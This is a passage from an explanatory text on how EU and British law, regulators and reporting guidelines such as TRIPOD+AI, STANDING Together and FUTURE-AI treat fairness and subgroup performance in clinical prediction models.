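Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must represent the target population well enough for the system's purpose. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for specific groups and describe the measures used to assess potentially discriminatory effects. Where appropriate, the instructions for users must also cover performance in specific groups.

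These duties require evidence about groups but do not define what counts as fair. A developer could report sensitivity by sex, calibration by age, and both measures by ethnicity. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or whether the developer should narrow it if doing so would make predictions worse for everyone.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

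European data protection law specially protects data on ethnicity and health, so an auditor may need a legal basis for using it even to look for discrimination between groups. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first consider whether other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need the data.

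This permission helps more with the first audit than with long-term monitoring. A hospital that deletes patients' ethnicity after correcting a model may have to collect it again to find out whether the gap has returned. The permission also doesn't help if nobody recorded the data in the first place. Sex and age are easier to check because they aren't specially protected categories.

The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions that have significant effects. The right covers systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as emergency triage, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It would help a patient understand a model's role in a decision, but it does not entitle them to the same prediction as a similar patient.

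### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Great Britain

European law uses the term indirect discrimination for something close to disparate impact. A neutral rule or practice is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. EU law applies this idea to racial discrimination in health care and to sex discrimination in many services. The main directive on age and disability covers only employment, so protection against those forms of discrimination in health care depends largely on national law.

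Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that conditional statistical parity fits this law best, and Matos and colleagues also connect the measure with European law. The EU's Court of Justice often compares the share of each group that a rule affects, which resembles statistical parity. The conditional version also allows for a legitimate factor, such as medical need, which helps to separate justifiable disadvantages from unjustifiable ones. Unlike equalised odds, it doesn't assume that the recorded outcomes are correct.

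The argument is useful but incomplete, because passing one statistical test can't guarantee that a model is lawful. The Court has no fixed threshold and examines each case in context. In the earlier diabetes example, the model satisfied conditional statistical parity but missed 30% of cases in group B and 20% in group A, and a patient from group B could reasonably call the missed cases the disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues propose their measure as a starting point for the Court's examination.

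In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination by service providers. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A provider can justify it by a legitimate aim when the characteristic is age, but not when it is race or sex, so separate thresholds by race would be legally risky in Britain too. The Act does permit proportionate positive action to overcome a disadvantage, but a hospital would need evidence that a lower threshold for one group was a proportionate response.

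Public bodies such as NHS hospitals also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not need to find that the software was biased. An NHS hospital that adopts a prediction model without asking how it performs in different groups could face a similar challenge. That risk is a stronger legal reason to compare performance between groups than anything in the wording of section 92.210.

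In 2021, the FDA, Canada's health ministry and Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), jointly published principles for machine learning. The principles recommend that data represent the intended patients, that tests take important subgroups into account, and that users be told how the model performs in appropriate subgroups. They don't specify a fairness measure.

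### What reporting guidelines request

Reporting guidelines list what a research paper should include so that readers can judge it. Journals may require authors to follow them, though they aren't laws. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, covers studies of clinical prediction models built with regression or machine learning. Researchers following it should describe known health inequalities between groups and any methods they used to make the model fairer. They should also report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups.

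The STANDING Together recommendations on data for medical AI, published in 2024, ask dataset creators to describe which groups are included, which are missing and how the data may be biased. They also ask developers to identify the groups at risk of harm in the model's particular use and to compare its performance between them. This is better than checking the same few attributes for every model. For a skin cancer model, skin type may matter more than the ethnic category in the hospital's records.

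FUTURE-AI, an international guideline published in 2025, includes fairness among its six principles for trustworthy medical AI, along with others such as robustness and explainability. It advises developers to identify possible sources of bias early, collect information about relevant patient characteristics, evaluate fairness and correct problems where necessary.

All three guidelines encourage comparisons between groups, and none makes an individual measure a standard requirement. They leave the choice of group measure largely open. This is sensible because a model that allocates scarce intensive-care beds may need a different check from one that guides statin treatment. But it also lets researchers see their results first and then choose the measure that makes their model look fairest. In the hospital example, reporting only positive predictive value would hide the model's higher error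 rates in group B. Researchers can guard against this by choosing their groups and measures before testing the model, and by publishing the confusion matrix for each group so that readers can calculate other measures.
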